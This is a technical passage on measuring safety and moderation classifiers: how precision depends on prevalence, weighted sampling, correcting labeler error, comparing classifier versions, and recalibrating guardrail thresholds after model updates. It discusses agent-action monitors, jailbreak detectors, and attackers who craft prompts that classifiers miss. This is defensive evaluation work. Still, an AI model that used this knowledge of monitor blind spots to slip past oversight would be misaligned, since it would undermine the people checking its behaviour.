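All these calculations assume that the test and real traffic differ only in their proportions of harmful and harmless items. Within each class, scores must have the same distribution in both, so that recall and the false-positive rate at a given threshold carry over. Weighting by kind of harmless text relaxes this assumption a little, because the scores of harmless items then need to match only within each kind.

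If the assumption is wrong, real precision could be lower or higher than estimated. Real harmful prompts may be subtler than those in the test. If recall at the stricter threshold were 50% instead of 70%, precision in the running example would fall from 46.8% to 38.6%. Real harmless text may also be easier to classify than the test text, even within one kind of text. If the false-positive rate were half as high and recall stayed at 70%, precision would rise to 63.8%. With both changes, it would be 55.7%.

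Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, had an unusual chance to check the formula against real outcomes, though not for a safety classifier. Their detector looks for economic announcements in the price of stock-index futures and flags any period with a sudden large move. Official calendars show which of the flagged periods really had an announcement. They ran the detector on three sets of dates:

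| Dates searched | Share with an announcement | Measured precision |
|---|---|---|
| US central bank's meeting calendar | 100% | 100% |
| First Fridays of the month | 82% | 91.0% |
| Business days 6 to 16 of the month | 10.5% | 18.3% |

For the bottom row, the formula predicted a precision of 0.177, and the measured value was 0.183. Averaging the precision of the top two rows would have predicted 0.955.

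This result is slightly less impressive than it seems, because Huang and colleagues used the recall measured on each set of dates. If recall and the false-positive rate both come from the same data as the precision, the formula has to be right. They were really testing whether a single false-positive rate, 36.1%, derived from the detector's rule, would hold on real dates, and it roughly did. Recall did vary, since their counts imply 90% for the central bank's meetings and about 66% for business days 6 to 16. With 90% recall, the formula would have predicted a precision of about 23% for those days, which is somewhat too high but far closer to the measured precision than 95.5%.

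The false-positive rate can vary much more than that. Abbasi and colleagues also tested AlignmentCheck, a released monitor that uses a language model to judge whether each of an agent's actions serves the user's request. They ran it with Claude Sonnet 5.5 on two benchmarks. Recall was almost the same, 88.3% and 87.4%, but the monitor flagged 3.8% of the harmless sessions in the first benchmark and 31.3% in the second. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 0.320 on the first and 0.054 on the second. The first has only 392 harmless sessions, so the interval for its precision is wide (0.203 to 0.591), but even the lower end is well above 0.054. Part of the difference again comes from the mix of harmless sessions, since the second benchmark deliberately includes hard ones.

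*HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu et al., 2024) provides the best evidence on real content. Annotators labeled 240,000 tweets drawn at random from one day in September 2022, covering eight languages and four English-speaking countries. On average, 0.7% were hateful. The average precision of public hate-speech detectors was 9.4% on these tweets, compared with 40% on academic datasets and 87.2% on a suite of short test cases written to probe known weaknesses.

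Much of that drop would have happened even if the scores had stayed the same, because hate is much rarer in random tweets and average precision falls as prevalence falls. Tonneau and colleagues don't separate the two effects, so the drop doesn't measure how badly the assumption fails. Calibrating all the results to one prevalence would have made the comparison fairer. In French, the average precision of Perspective, a widely used toxicity detector, was 40.1% on academic data and 37.7% on the random tweets. If the academic data contained much more hate, as such datasets usually do, Perspective probably separated hate from other content better on the random tweets than on the academic data.

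Their analysis of individual errors is more informative. Tweets that were offensive but not hateful were 2.5 to 19 times as common as hateful ones, and they made up about a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample. Annotators had disagreed more often about the hateful tweets that detectors missed, and political hate was overrepresented among those tweets in 10 of the 12 samples. So some of the real harmful text was indeed subtler than what the detectors were built for, or of a different kind, but some of the real harmless text was also hard to classify.

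The study also gives a rough operating point on real traffic. If reviewers checked the top-scoring 1% of tweets, they would find 20% to 40% of the hate in most samples. At the average prevalence of 0.7%, that corresponds to a false-positive rate of about 0.8% and a precision of roughly 14% to 28%.

Medical researchers have studied the same assumption for much longer, because doctors often apply a test's published error rates to patients unlike those in the original study. *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence* (Murad, Lin and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 6,909 studies of diagnostic tests. Where a disease was more common, tests tended to have higher recall and higher false-positive rates. *Variation of a test's sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence* (Leeflang, Reitsma and colleagues, 2013) had found the same pattern for false-positive rates in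 a smaller sample, but no consistent pattern for recall. Leeflang and colleagues think the likely cause is that the mix of patients changes with prevalence.

If content classifiers behave like medical tests, both recall and the false-positive rate should be lower in real traffic than on a test set full of harmful items. At a given prevalence, lower recall reduces precision and a lower false-positive rate raises it, and the second effect could easily be larger. A drop in recall from 80% to 75% cuts the odds that a flagged item is harmful by about 6%, while a drop in the false-positive rate from 10% to 5% doubles them. The analogy with medical tests may not hold, however, because whoever builds a safety test chooses its harmful and harmless items separately. The link between prevalence and difficulty may therefore be weaker than in a clinic, or may even be reversed.

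Once the classifier is in use, the deployer can check the prediction against the actual number of flags. In the running example, the formula predicts 748 flags per 100,000 prompts at the stricter threshold. If the actual number is 2,000, at least one of the inputs is wrong, although the deployer can't tell which from the total. By labeling a random sample of 400 flags, the deployer can measure precision to within about five percentage points without assuming anything about the scores. The sample can't be used to measure recall, because it doesn't include the harmful prompts that the classifier missed.

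## Estimating how common harmful content is

The 0.5% share of harmful prompts in the running example was an assumption. A deployer has to estimate this share by labeling a sample of its own traffic, and must first decide what unit to count and what qualifies as harmful.

### Units and policies

Suppose the service's 100,000 daily prompts come from 10,000 users, who each have two conversations of five prompts. The 500 harmful prompts could fill 100 conversations or be spread across 500, so the share of conversations with a harmful prompt could be anywhere from 0.5% to 2.5%. For users, the range is 0.5% to 5%. The prevalence in the precision formula must therefore be for the same unit that the classifier scores, whether that is prompts, conversations or users.

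Social platforms usually count views, on the assumption that a post does more harm the more people see it. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, define prevalence at Pinterest on a given day as:

prevalence = Σ CⱼYⱼ / Σ Cⱼ

Cⱼ is the number of views of item j, and Yⱼ is 1 if the item violates the policy and 0 if it doesn't. For a classifier that scores each post once, at upload, the right measure is the share of posts that violate the policy rather than the share of views.

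The table below gives some published figures. The Facebook and Instagram rows come from Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) and the YouTube row from YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate*. The Cisco rate comes from Berlin and Swanda's *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), and the estimates for two Reddit forums come from Wei, Zufall and Jia's *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2024).

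| Service and period | Kind of content | Unit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, April–June 2026 | Nudity and sexual activity | Views | 0.07–0.08% |
| Facebook, April–June 2026 | Violent and graphic | Views | 0.20–0.21% |
| Instagram, April–June 2026 | Violent and graphic | Views | 0.14–0.15% |
| YouTube, late 2020 | Any violation except spam | Views | 0.16–0.18% |
| Cisco production traffic, 2026 | Harassment | Conversations | 0.88% |
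| r/legaladvice, December 2022 | Personal attacks | Visible comments | 1.5% |
| r/politics, December 2022 | Personal attacks | Visible comments | 7.0% |

Deployers should check what each of these numbers covers before using it. CNET's *YouTube shares how many times rule-breaking videos get viewed* explains that YouTube counts a view even if the viewer stops before the violation. The platform figures also cover only the harm that remains after moderation. Meta describes prevalence as the views of violating content that it failed to prevent, and leaves out private messages. Harmful content will be more common among posts that a classifier screens before publication. On r/legaladvice, moderators had removed 7.65% of comments. If all of those had been personal attacks, the attack rate before moderation would have been about 9%, six times the visible rate.

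Estimates of how common harmful content is depend on the policy that defines it as much as on the unit counted. According to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*, stricter rules on online gambling slightly raised YouTube's rate in early 2025. Berlin and Swanda had one model label 392 test conversations under several definitions of nonviolent crime. Depending on which two definitions were compared, the labels differed on 21% to 59% of the conversations.

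Even with a fixed policy, a change in labeling can look like a change in content. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes an apparent rise in the prevalence of nudity on Instagram, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, to changes in reviewers' training and workflows. It also announced that the next reports would use AI in measuring prevalence. Those later reports show violent content on Facebook rising from 0.15–0.16% to 0.20–0.21%. Meta attributes this rise to real-world events, but the new method could explain part of it.

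### The cost of a random sample

The simplest method is to label a random sample and count the harmful items. To get within a relative error e of prevalence p, with 95% confidence, the sample needs about this many items:

n = (1.96 / e)² × (1 − p) / p

Wei and colleagues calculate that estimating prevalence with a relative error of 20% takes 9,508 labels when the prevalence is 1% and 95,941 when it is 0.1%. The running example, with a prevalence of 0.5%, needs about 19,100 labels, or about 160 hours of work at half a minute per prompt. Whenever harm is rare, the sample has to contain roughly 96 harmful items to reach this accuracy, and labelers spend most of their time reading harmless text to find them.

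If a random sample of n items contains nothing harmful, the 95% upper limit on prevalence is about 3/n. So finding nothing harmful in a random sample of 3,000 prompts shows only that prevalence is probably below 0.1%. Meta publishes only an upper limit for its rarest violations.

### Sampling risky items more often

A deployer can find more harmful items for the same effort by sampling likely ones at a higher rate, then giving each item a weight equal to one over its chance of selection. In the running example, the stricter threshold flags 748 of 100,000 prompts. Suppose the deployer labels 400 of those and 4,000 of the rest:

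| Group | Prompts | Labeled | Harmful among them | Weight | Estimated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 748 | 400 | 187 | 1.87 | 350 |
| Not flagged | 99,252 | 4,000 | 6 | 24.8 | 149 |

The weighted estimate is 499 harmful prompts, or 0.5%. Without the weights, it would be 4.4% (193 of 4,400). The 95% interval is roughly 0.40% to 0.67%, compared with 0.31% to 0.76% for a simple random sample of 4,400 prompts. Almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the six harmful prompts that the classifier missed, so extra labels should go to the unflagged group.

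Pinterest does this every day without dividing content into groups. Its chance of drawing an item is proportional to C × (s + ε), where C is the item's views, s is a risk score from its existing safety models, and ε is a small constant that gives every item some chance of selection. Items without a score get the day's median. With dᵢ as the chance of drawing item i, the estimate is:

prevalence = Σ (CᵢYᵢ / dᵢ) / Σ (Cᵢ / dᵢ)

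Here the sums cover only the sampled items. The views cancel in C/d, so each item's weight depends only on its risk score. An item with half the risk score of another counts about twice as much.

A language model then labels the sample, using a written policy that specialists have reviewed. Dobi and colleagues report that this costs less than a tenth as much as human labeling. They typically label 10,000 to 100,000 items a day for each policy area. In the three areas they describe, violating items were 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 times as common in samples drawn using risk scores as in samples drawn by views alone. The system can detect week-to-week relative changes of 5% to 6.5%. Pinterest doesn't publish its absolute prevalence, so outsiders can't compare it with other platforms. The measured rates correlate only weakly with confirmed user reports, which suggests that reports are a poor substitute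 for sampling.

Favoring risky items too strongly when sampling makes the estimate less precise, because the occasional harmful item with a low score then gets a very large weight. Dobi and colleagues simulated this by raising the risk score to different powers. With a power of 1, the confidence interval was 46% narrower than when sampling ignored the score, but with a power of 4 it was 2.9 times as wide as with a power of 1. When they made the scores less accurate, the interval widened by 27% to 63%, but the estimate stayed unbiased.

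The same weighting works for quantities other than prevalence. Berlin and Swanda, at Cisco, tested whether language models label conversations more consistently with a long rulebook (over 300 lines for harassment) than with a paragraph. For each category, they sampled 200 conversations that their production pipeline had flagged as possibly harmful and 1,000 that it had classified as harmless. They re-weighted the disagreements between models to production rates, such as 0.88% for harassment. On harassing intent, disagreement between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 11.5 per 1,000 conversations with the paragraph to 0.7 with the rulebook. The largest reduction for any pair of models was 57-fold.

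The rulebook probably helps, but the size of the improvement is very uncertain. If the weights follow the two groups' shares of traffic, a disagreement on one harmless conversation adds about 1 per 1,000 to the result, and a disagreement on one suspected conversation adds only 0.04. A result of 0.7 therefore means the models never disagreed on the 1,000 harmless conversations. But zero in 1,000 is compatible with a true rate of up to 3 per 1,000. The published margin of ±0.3 comes from a bootstrap, which can't include kinds of disagreement missing from the sample. Berlin and Swanda also don't explain how they labeled the traffic behind the 0.88%, so it may be closer to a flag rate than to true prevalence.

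### Correcting for the labeler's mistakes

Labelers make mistakes too, whether they are people or models. Let θ be the true prevalence, r the labeler's recall and f its false-positive rate. The labeler marks a share rθ of all items correctly as harmful and a share f(1 − θ) wrongly, so the measured prevalence m is:

m = rθ + f(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen formula, which two epidemiologists published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

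θ = (m − f) / (r − f)

Suppose a language model labels a random sample of the service's prompts with 90% recall and a 0.5% false-positive rate. If 0.5% of prompts are harmful, the model will correctly flag 0.45% of the sample as harmful and wrongly flag almost 0.5%, for a measured prevalence of 0.95%, nearly twice the true figure. The formula corrects this to (0.95% − 0.5%) / (90% − 0.5%), or 0.5%.

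When harm is rare, the false-positive rate matters far more than recall because it applies to nearly every item. If the deployer thought the labeler's recall was 80% instead of 90%, the corrected estimate would be 0.56%. If it thought the false-positive rate was 0.4% instead of 0.5%, the estimate would be 0.61%, which is further off even though the rate was wrong by only 0.1 percentage points.

To measure a false-positive rate of 0.5% to within 0.1 percentage points, the deployer needs people to check about 19,100 harmless prompts, as many as it would need to estimate the prevalence directly. The correction is worthwhile if the labeler's false-positive rate is far below the prevalence, or if the deployer can reuse the check for many days of measurement, as Pinterest can.

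People must check the labeler on items from the same traffic it is used to measure. On one of Pinterest's test sets, a majority vote of three models had a false-positive rate 2.7 percentage points below that of a single human reviewer, so the reviewer's rate was at least 2.7%. In ordinary traffic with a prevalence of 0.1%, that rate would produce at least 27 false positives for every harmful item. The reviewer's actual rate in ordinary traffic is probably much lower, because test sets tend to contain many borderline items. Dobi and colleagues therefore estimate the labeler's error rates on a random part of the daily sample, using the same weights.

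For internal monitoring, Pinterest normally uses the uncorrected prevalence. It applies the formula only when the labeler's false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when the labeler's bias is large enough to be mistaken for a real trend. That makes sense for tracking trends, since a constant error mostly cancels out. A deployer who needs the absolute level should correct for recall as well. A labeler that finds 70% of harmful items and makes no false positives would underestimate prevalence by 30%.

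The formula fails when the labeler's results contain too little information. If the labeler in the example marked only 0.4% of a sample as harmful, the corrected prevalence would be −0.11%. The deployer should then report an upper limit or label more items, because rounding up to zero would suggest that there is no harmful content. If the labeler's recall is close to its false-positive rate, the denominator is close to zero and small errors cause large changes in the estimate.

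In the worst case, the labeler flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an automated quality check on an AI agent that takes food orders. The check flagged none of 100 test conversations, in which human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. It responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules, so no formula could estimate the prevalence of the other defects from the failure rate it reported. This was a test of service quality, but a content classifier that never flags a certain kind of harm would cause the same problem.

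### Finding the harm that moderation missed

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report indicators of the accuracy of their automated moderation. Wei and colleagues argue that these indicators should be precision and recall, because accuracy can be high even when a system misses many violations. They built a simple keyword filter and ran it on 1.7 million news comments, 5.9% of them toxic. The filter caught only 33% of the toxic comments, but its accuracy was nearly 95%.

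A platform can estimate precision by labeling a sample of what it removed, but to estimate recall it must also estimate how many violations it left up. The researchers sort visible comments into equal-sized groups by classifier score, label a few in each group, and then do most of the remaining labeling in groups where harmful and harmless comments are mixed. On the news comments, this required up to 50% fewer labels than random sampling. A poor classifier makes the method less efficient but doesn't bias it, because people decide every label and every comment can be selected.

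They also tried the method on six Reddit forums, with 400 labeled comments from each. Moderators had removed at most 9.9% of personal attacks on r/politics and at most 83.6% on r/legaladvice. These are upper limits because the calculation treats every removed comment as a personal attack, and r/legaladvice moderators remove many comments just for being off topic.

The published confidence intervals seem too narrow. For r/politics, the paper gives an interval of 6.4% to 7.6% for the share of visible comments that are attacks. By the paper's calculation, getting within 20% of the true share would take 1,033 labels, so an interval based on 400 labels should run from about 5% to 9%. Wider intervals would not eliminate the large difference between the two forums.

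The deployer in the running example can estimate recall from its own weighted sample. It estimated 350 harmful prompts among the flagged ones and 149 among the rest, so recall is about 70%. Because the second figure is based on six prompts, the true recall could be anywhere from about 52% to 86%. This estimate applies to the harmful prompts the service actually receives, unlike the recall from the test set.

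### Why the classifier's own flags are not enough

Estimating prevalence requires checking unflagged prompts as well as flagged ones. In the running example, the true prevalence is 0.5%, but the flag rate is 2.6% at the default threshold and 0.75% at the stricter one. Checking the flags by hand and counting only the correct ones gives 0.35% at the stricter threshold. This estimate assumes that the classifier missed nothing, so recall calculated from it would be 100%.

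The Rogan–Gladen formula estimates prevalence from the flag rate, but the estimate depends on the error rates measured on the test set. If the false-positive rate rose from 0.3% to 0.5%, the estimated prevalence would fall from 0.64% to 0.36%. A deployer using this estimate also couldn't check the error rates by comparing the predicted number of flags with the actual number, because the two would always match, even if the error rates were wrong.

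Platforms' removal statistics have the same weakness. Facebook (2021) reported that, of the hate speech it removed, its systems had found over 97% before users reported it, up from 23.6%, but warned that this rate does not measure what the company misses. Business Standard's *India leads the world in YouTube video takedowns, ahead of the US* (2026) reports that automated systems were first to detect about 11 million of the 11.15 million videos that YouTube removed from April to June 2026. These figures also do not include violating videos that stayed up.

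### Reporting precision over a range

Since prevalence is always uncertain, a report should give precision at both ends of the plausible range of prevalence. For the weighted sample's interval of 0.40% to 0.67%, precision at the stricter threshold is between 41% and 54%. If the false-positive rate is also uncertain, from 0.3% to 0.5%, precision ranges from 36% to 61%. A deployer with no estimate of prevalence can instead report the prevalence needed to reach a given precision. At this threshold, for example, 90% of flags are correct only if prevalence is at least about 4.9%.

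An annual average can be misleading if harm is seasonal. Suppose prevalence is 0.3% for ten months and 1.5% for the two months around an election. Average prevalence is 0.5% and precision over the year is about 47%, but precision is 35% in the quiet months and 73% in the busy ones. The number of flags per 100,000 prompts rises from about 610 to 1,440, which matters more for staffing than the average. The report should give separate figures for quiet and busy periods.

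Attackers can change prevalence much faster, and they also choose prompts that the classifier is likely to miss. Suppose that during an attack 5% of prompts are harmful and the classifier catches only 20% of them. Per 100,000 prompts, it would produce 1,000 correct flags and 380 false ones. Precision would rise to 72%, but 4,000 harmful prompts would get through. For an attack scenario, the deployer should vary recall along with prevalence and report the number of missed prompts next to the precision.

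## Interpreting a rise in false positives between two classifiers or versions

Precision can change when developers update a classifier, even if the traffic stays the same. Suppose a new version of the invented classifier has 94% recall and a pooled false-positive rate of 8% at its default threshold, up from 90% and 4% for the old version on the same test set. The false-positive inflation, which is the new rate divided by the old one, is 2. A reader who sees that false positives have doubled will probably conclude that the new version is worse.

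A rise in false positives may not mean that the new version is worse at separating harmful prompts from harmless ones. It may give higher scores to every kind of text, so that a threshold of 0.5 flags more prompts than it used to. This lowers the effective threshold, and the deployer can correct it by raising the threshold setting. The other possible cause is weaker separation, where the new version ranks more harmless prompts above harmful ones, and no threshold can fix that. An update can also do both. The increase in recall suggests that the effective threshold fell, but it doesn't rule out a loss of separation.

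### Comparing recall at the same budget

To tell the two causes apart, the deployer sets each version's threshold to the same pooled budget on the same harmless prompts, then compares recall on the same harmful prompts. The budget fixes the threshold by rank, so if an update added 0.2 to every score, or stretched the scores without changing their order, the same prompts would still be in the top 1% and recall would stay the same. A change in recall at a fixed budget therefore means the order has changed.

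The old version has 70% recall at a 1% false-positive budget. If the new version also has 70%, only the effective threshold has moved, at least at this budget, and the deployer can adopt the new version with a higher threshold without losing recall. If the new version has 45%, it separates harmful from benign prompts less well. For the same 100 false alarms, it misses 1,100 of the 2,000 harmful prompts instead of 600, a loss that its 94% recall at the default threshold does not show.

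The comparison needs a paired interval for the difference in recall. Two versions of a classifier usually misclassify many of the same prompts, so their measured recalls tend to rise and fall together from one sample to the next. The old version's recall at the 1% budget is uncertain by about 4 points either way. With separate test sets for the two versions, the difference would be uncertain by about 5.7 points. With shared prompts and a correlation of 0.8 between the two sampling errors, that falls to 2.5 points. A drop from 70% to 66% would be clear with shared prompts but could easily be chance with separate test sets.

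The bootstrap described earlier gives a paired interval if, in each round, the evaluator draws one set of prompts, resets both thresholds on it and records the difference in recall. The software by Robin and colleagues includes a test of this kind. An interval that contains zero doesn't prove the versions are equal. If it runs from −2 to +3 points, the new version has probably lost no more than 2 points of recall, but if it runs from −12 to +10, the evaluation was too small to support much of a conclusion.

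If the deployer has only published figures for the old version, it can set the new version to the old one's false-positive rate, here 4%, and see whether recall reaches 90%. Goehausen and Sousa (2026) use this method in *GATE AI* to compare their company's detector of prompt injections and jailbreaks with competitors' published results. They acknowledge that it slightly overstates their own results because they choose each threshold on the same items they score. Where a competitor had published no false-positive rate, they assumed 1%, so those comparisons aren't really matched. The method also requires testing both classifiers on the same items.

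An update can shift a classifier's scores and also improve how well they separate positives from negatives. Qin, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing different versions of computer-aided detection products when reading chest X-rays*, ran old and new versions of two tuberculosis detectors on the same 12,890 images. Version 6 of one product, CAD4TB, flagged about 30% of people without tuberculosis at a threshold of 69, and version 7 did so at a threshold of 44. Recall at those thresholds was 80.9% for version 6 and 91.5% for version 7. The published figures imply that if a clinic had upgraded and kept the threshold of 69, its false-positive rate would have dropped below 24%, but its recall would have been between 80% and 88%. The clinic might then have concluded that the new version was hardly better at finding tuberculosis.

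### Why one budget isn't enough

Suppose that the new version is the one with 45% recall at a 1% budget, and that the deployer also tests other budgets:

| False-positive budget | Recall, old version | Recall, new version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 58% | 28% |
| 1% | 70% | 45% |
| 4% | 90% | 84% |
| 8% | 94% | 94% |
| 12% | 96% | 97% |

The ROC curves, which plot recall against the false-positive rate, cross at about 8%. A service that blocks prompts automatically needs a lower rate than that, so it should keep the old version, which has higher recall in that range. A service that passes flags to a second classifier might accept a 12% rate and would do slightly better with the new version. A developer who compared the versions only at 8% would miss the new version's loss of recall at lower rates.

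Robin and colleagues compared a neurological score and a blood protein as predictors of a poor outcome in 141 patients with bleeding around the brain, using the area under part of the ROC curve. With the false-positive rate limited to 10%, the areas were nearly equal, at 3.1% for the neurological score and 3.0% for the protein (a perfect test would have 10%). With recall required to be at least 90%, the neurological score had 4.3% and the protein 1.4%. They needed a test with few false positives, so the two were equally good for their purpose. The ROC curves of a guard with and without reasoning probably cross too, since in the Apple study reasoning raised accuracy at the default threshold but cut recall at a 1% false-positive rate by two-thirds.

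A report should therefore give recall at the budget the service plans to use and at a few budgets on either side. The evaluator should choose these budgets before seeing the results, because when the curves cross, someone who picks the budget afterwards can produce almost any ranking.

Equal overall recall can also hide lower recall for one kind of harm. Tehabsim and colleagues changed the example prompts that some jailbreak detectors use for comparison, and reset the threshold after each change. Better detection of one jailbreak family could come with worse detection of others. A comparison of versions, like a report on a single version, should break recall down by category at the common budget.

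### What inflation does to precision

If recall stays the same and the false-positive rate rises by a factor of r, the odds that a flag is correct fall by a factor of r at any prevalence. This follows from the odds form of the precision formula. When harm is so rare that precision is low, precision is almost equal to those odds, so it falls by nearly a factor of r. When precision is high to begin with, it falls much less.

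On the test set, the new version makes 1,880 correct flags and 800 false ones at its default threshold, so precision falls from 81.8% to 70.1%. At a prevalence of 0.5%, with the same benign mix, precision nearly halves, from 10.2% to 5.6%. False positives doubled, but recall also rose slightly, so the odds that a flag is correct fall by a factor of 1.9 in both cases. For every 100,000 prompts at this prevalence, the new version catches 20 more harmful ones and raises 3,980 more false alarms, or 199 for each additional catch.

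*Fusion Under Component Failure* (Singh, Verma and colleagues, 2026) compares a single detector of AI-generated images with an ensemble that combines its score with those of four other detectors. The test set was 2,000 pictures of faces, half of them generated. At a threshold of 0.5, both classified 94.7% of the images correctly. But the single detector flagged 0.7% of the real photographs and the ensemble flagged 6.6%, or 9.4 times as many, while recall was 90.1% for the single detector and 96.0% for the ensemble. If 1% of images were AI-generated, precision would be 0.565 for the single detector and 0.128 for the ensemble. The single detector made only 7 false positives, so its precision could be anywhere from about 0.39 to 0.76, but even the low end is three times the ensemble's figure.

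The ensemble seems to separate the images slightly worse than the single detector, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.990 against 0.996. When both detectors used thresholds tuned on other images from the same collection, the single detector made 72 errors and the ensemble 98. That gap is far smaller than a 9.4-fold inflation suggests, so much of the inflation probably comes from where 0.5 falls on each detector's score scale. Recall at a common false-positive rate would have settled the question, but Singh and colleagues don't report it.

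They also retrained the ensemble on the same collection, which gives a clearer example of a threshold effect. The retrained ensemble had the better area under the curve, 0.9985, yet its published accuracy and precision imply a false-positive rate of 2.0% at the 0.5 threshold, almost three times the single detector's. At 1% prevalence its precision would be about 0.33. (None of these figures is a good guide to other images, because the real and generated pictures in this collection have different JPEG compression settings, which the detectors may have picked up on.)

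Reported improvements are just as ambiguous. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an updated classifier cut the number of biology requests diverted to a less capable model by about 85%. The original classifier was designed to block almost all biology queries. Anthropic describes both causes. It moved the boundary to allow more harmless requests, and the retrained classifier was better at telling harmless requests from risky ones. Anthropic checked that the new version still "generally" triggers on harmful content but published no recall figure, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 85% drop came from better separation.

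### What happens when nobody resets the threshold

A reasonable objection to comparing classifiers at a matched false-positive budget is that users experience only the threshold that the developer shipped or the deployer set long ago. If that threshold now blocks twice as many harmless requests, it doesn't help users much that a different threshold wouldn't. Some products return only a verdict, so the deployer can't change the threshold at all.

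*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* measures how much damage an unchanged threshold can do. The researchers trained linear probes on a language model's activations and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then replaced the language model with a later version, kept the probe and threshold the same, and reran the same prompts. They made 18 such comparisons. In most of the first nine, the update turned a base model into one tuned to follow instructions. The other nine, chosen by a rule fixed in advance, were mostly later releases or training stages of models already tuned that way. To reduce the effect of chance, the researchers averaged each result over five probes and 1,000 random divisions of the harmless prompts.

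The false-positive rate at least doubled in 8 of the first nine comparisons and 2 of the second nine. The largest rise came when the instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B replaced the base version. On one dataset, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12% and recall from 39.6% to 79.1%. At a prevalence of 0.5%, precision would have fallen from about 16% to 2.6%. The area under the ROC curve fell only from 0.917 to 0.911, so anyone who monitored only that measure would have seen nothing wrong. The area changed by no more than 0.006 in any of the 18 comparisons.

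A fall in false positives can be just as misleading. Between two instruction-tuned releases of Mistral 7B, the false-positive rate dropped to about a twentieth of its old value, but recall also dropped, from 73.8% to 36.5%.

Small changes in scores can have such large effects because a tight budget puts the threshold far out in the tail of the harmless scores. If those scores follow a normal distribution, the threshold that flags 1% of them is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. If an update raises every score by one standard deviation, the same threshold is only 1.33 standard deviations above the new mean, and it flags 9.2% of harmless prompts. The same shift turns a 5% rate into 26% and a 0.1% rate into 1.8%, so the rate rises about 5-fold at the loosest of these budgets and 18-fold at the tightest. If the scores of harmful prompts shift by the same amount, separation doesn't change.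 In the study, too, the rate doubled less often with a 5% target, in 5 of the 18 comparisons instead of 10.

The researchers then reset the thresholds by running 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the updated model once, which required no new labels. In all nine comparisons of the first group, the average false-positive rate returned to within 2% of its target. Recall stayed close to its old level or rose in seven of them. In the other two, both from the large Mistral update, it fell from 39.6% to 35.1% on one dataset and from 71.3% to 62.6% on the other. So the deployer could undo most of the inflation by resetting the thresholds, but the large Mistral update had also weakened separation at the 1% budget, even though the area under the curve barely changed.

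The rate of doubling in the first group probably overstates the risk of an ordinary update. Few services go from a base model to an instruction-tuned one, and the tuned models received raw text without their usual chat format. In the second group, the two updates that doubled the false-positive rate also changed the input format, and none of the six that kept the format doubled it. All the models were open and had at most 9 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

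The study partly supports the objection, because the false alarms at the old threshold would have been real and the deployer might not have known about them. But judged by those figures alone, most of the updated models would have seemed much harder to guard, although a new threshold restored nearly all of the lost performance. A deployer needs both comparisons. The comparison at the current threshold shows what users will experience if the service upgrades and changes nothing else, and the comparison at a matched false-positive budget shows the performance the service can get by resetting the threshold. If the product doesn't let the deployer adjust the threshold, only the first comparison is relevant.

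### Watching the flag rate and recalibrating

A deployer can't always tell that a classifier has changed. OpenAI's guide, for example, uses a model name that ends in "latest", so an upgrade could change the scores without the deployer doing anything. The share of prompts flagged is the easiest warning sign to track, because it needs no labels. In the running example, the classifier is expected to flag 748 prompts a day. If flags were independent, the daily count would usually fall within about 55 of that number, but in practice flags cluster, so the normal range is wider.

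Each row below gives daily figures at the same threshold:

| What has changed | Correct flags | False flags | All flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 350 | 398 | 748 | 46.8% |
| False-positive rate doubles to 0.8% | 350 | 796 | 1,146 | 30.5% |
| Prevalence rises to 1.07% | 749 | 396 | 1,145 | 65.4% |
| False-positive rate rises to 0.6% and recall falls to 30% | 150 | 597 | 747 | 20.1% |

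A worse classifier and a rise in harmful prompts can increase the flag rate by the same amount. A deployer can tell which happened by labeling a few hundred flagged prompts, since precision falls if the classifier got worse and rises if harmful prompts became more common. In the last row, the classifier gets much worse but the flag rate stays the same, so a deployer should regularly label some flagged prompts even when the flag rate is steady.

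Before an upgrade, the deployer can avoid most of this guesswork by running both versions on the same live traffic for a few days and acting only on the old version's flags. Any difference between the versions then can't be due to prevalence, which is the same for both. The deployer should also run its stored harmless prompts through the new version and count how many exceed the current threshold. In the frozen-probe study, this count identified 94% of the cases in which the false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved, while criteria based on the area under the ROC curve identified 2%. The count also wrongly indicated such a change in 11% of the other cases, partly because 1,000 prompts produce only about ten false positives at a 1% rate. Each kind of harmless text should be counted separately, because the false-positive rate can rise for just one of them.

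Recalibration makes sense whenever the classifier or the model whose activations it reads changes. It may also be necessary when neither has changed. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), which presents a detector of inputs altered to fool a classifier, calls for fresh harmless data after a change in the preprocessing or in the population that the system serves. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers ran Google's mammography system at 12 sites without letting it affect care, the data differed enough from the earlier test data that the threshold needed recalibration.

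The deployer should recalibrate on harmless prompts rather than adjust the threshold until the overall flag rate returns to normal. If harmful prompts have become more common, keeping the flag rate constant makes the classifier miss more of them. The frozen-probe study tested such a rule on unlabeled traffic that was 1% harmful before the update and 5% harmful after it. Recall fell to between 20% and 32%, and the false-positive rate was well below its target.

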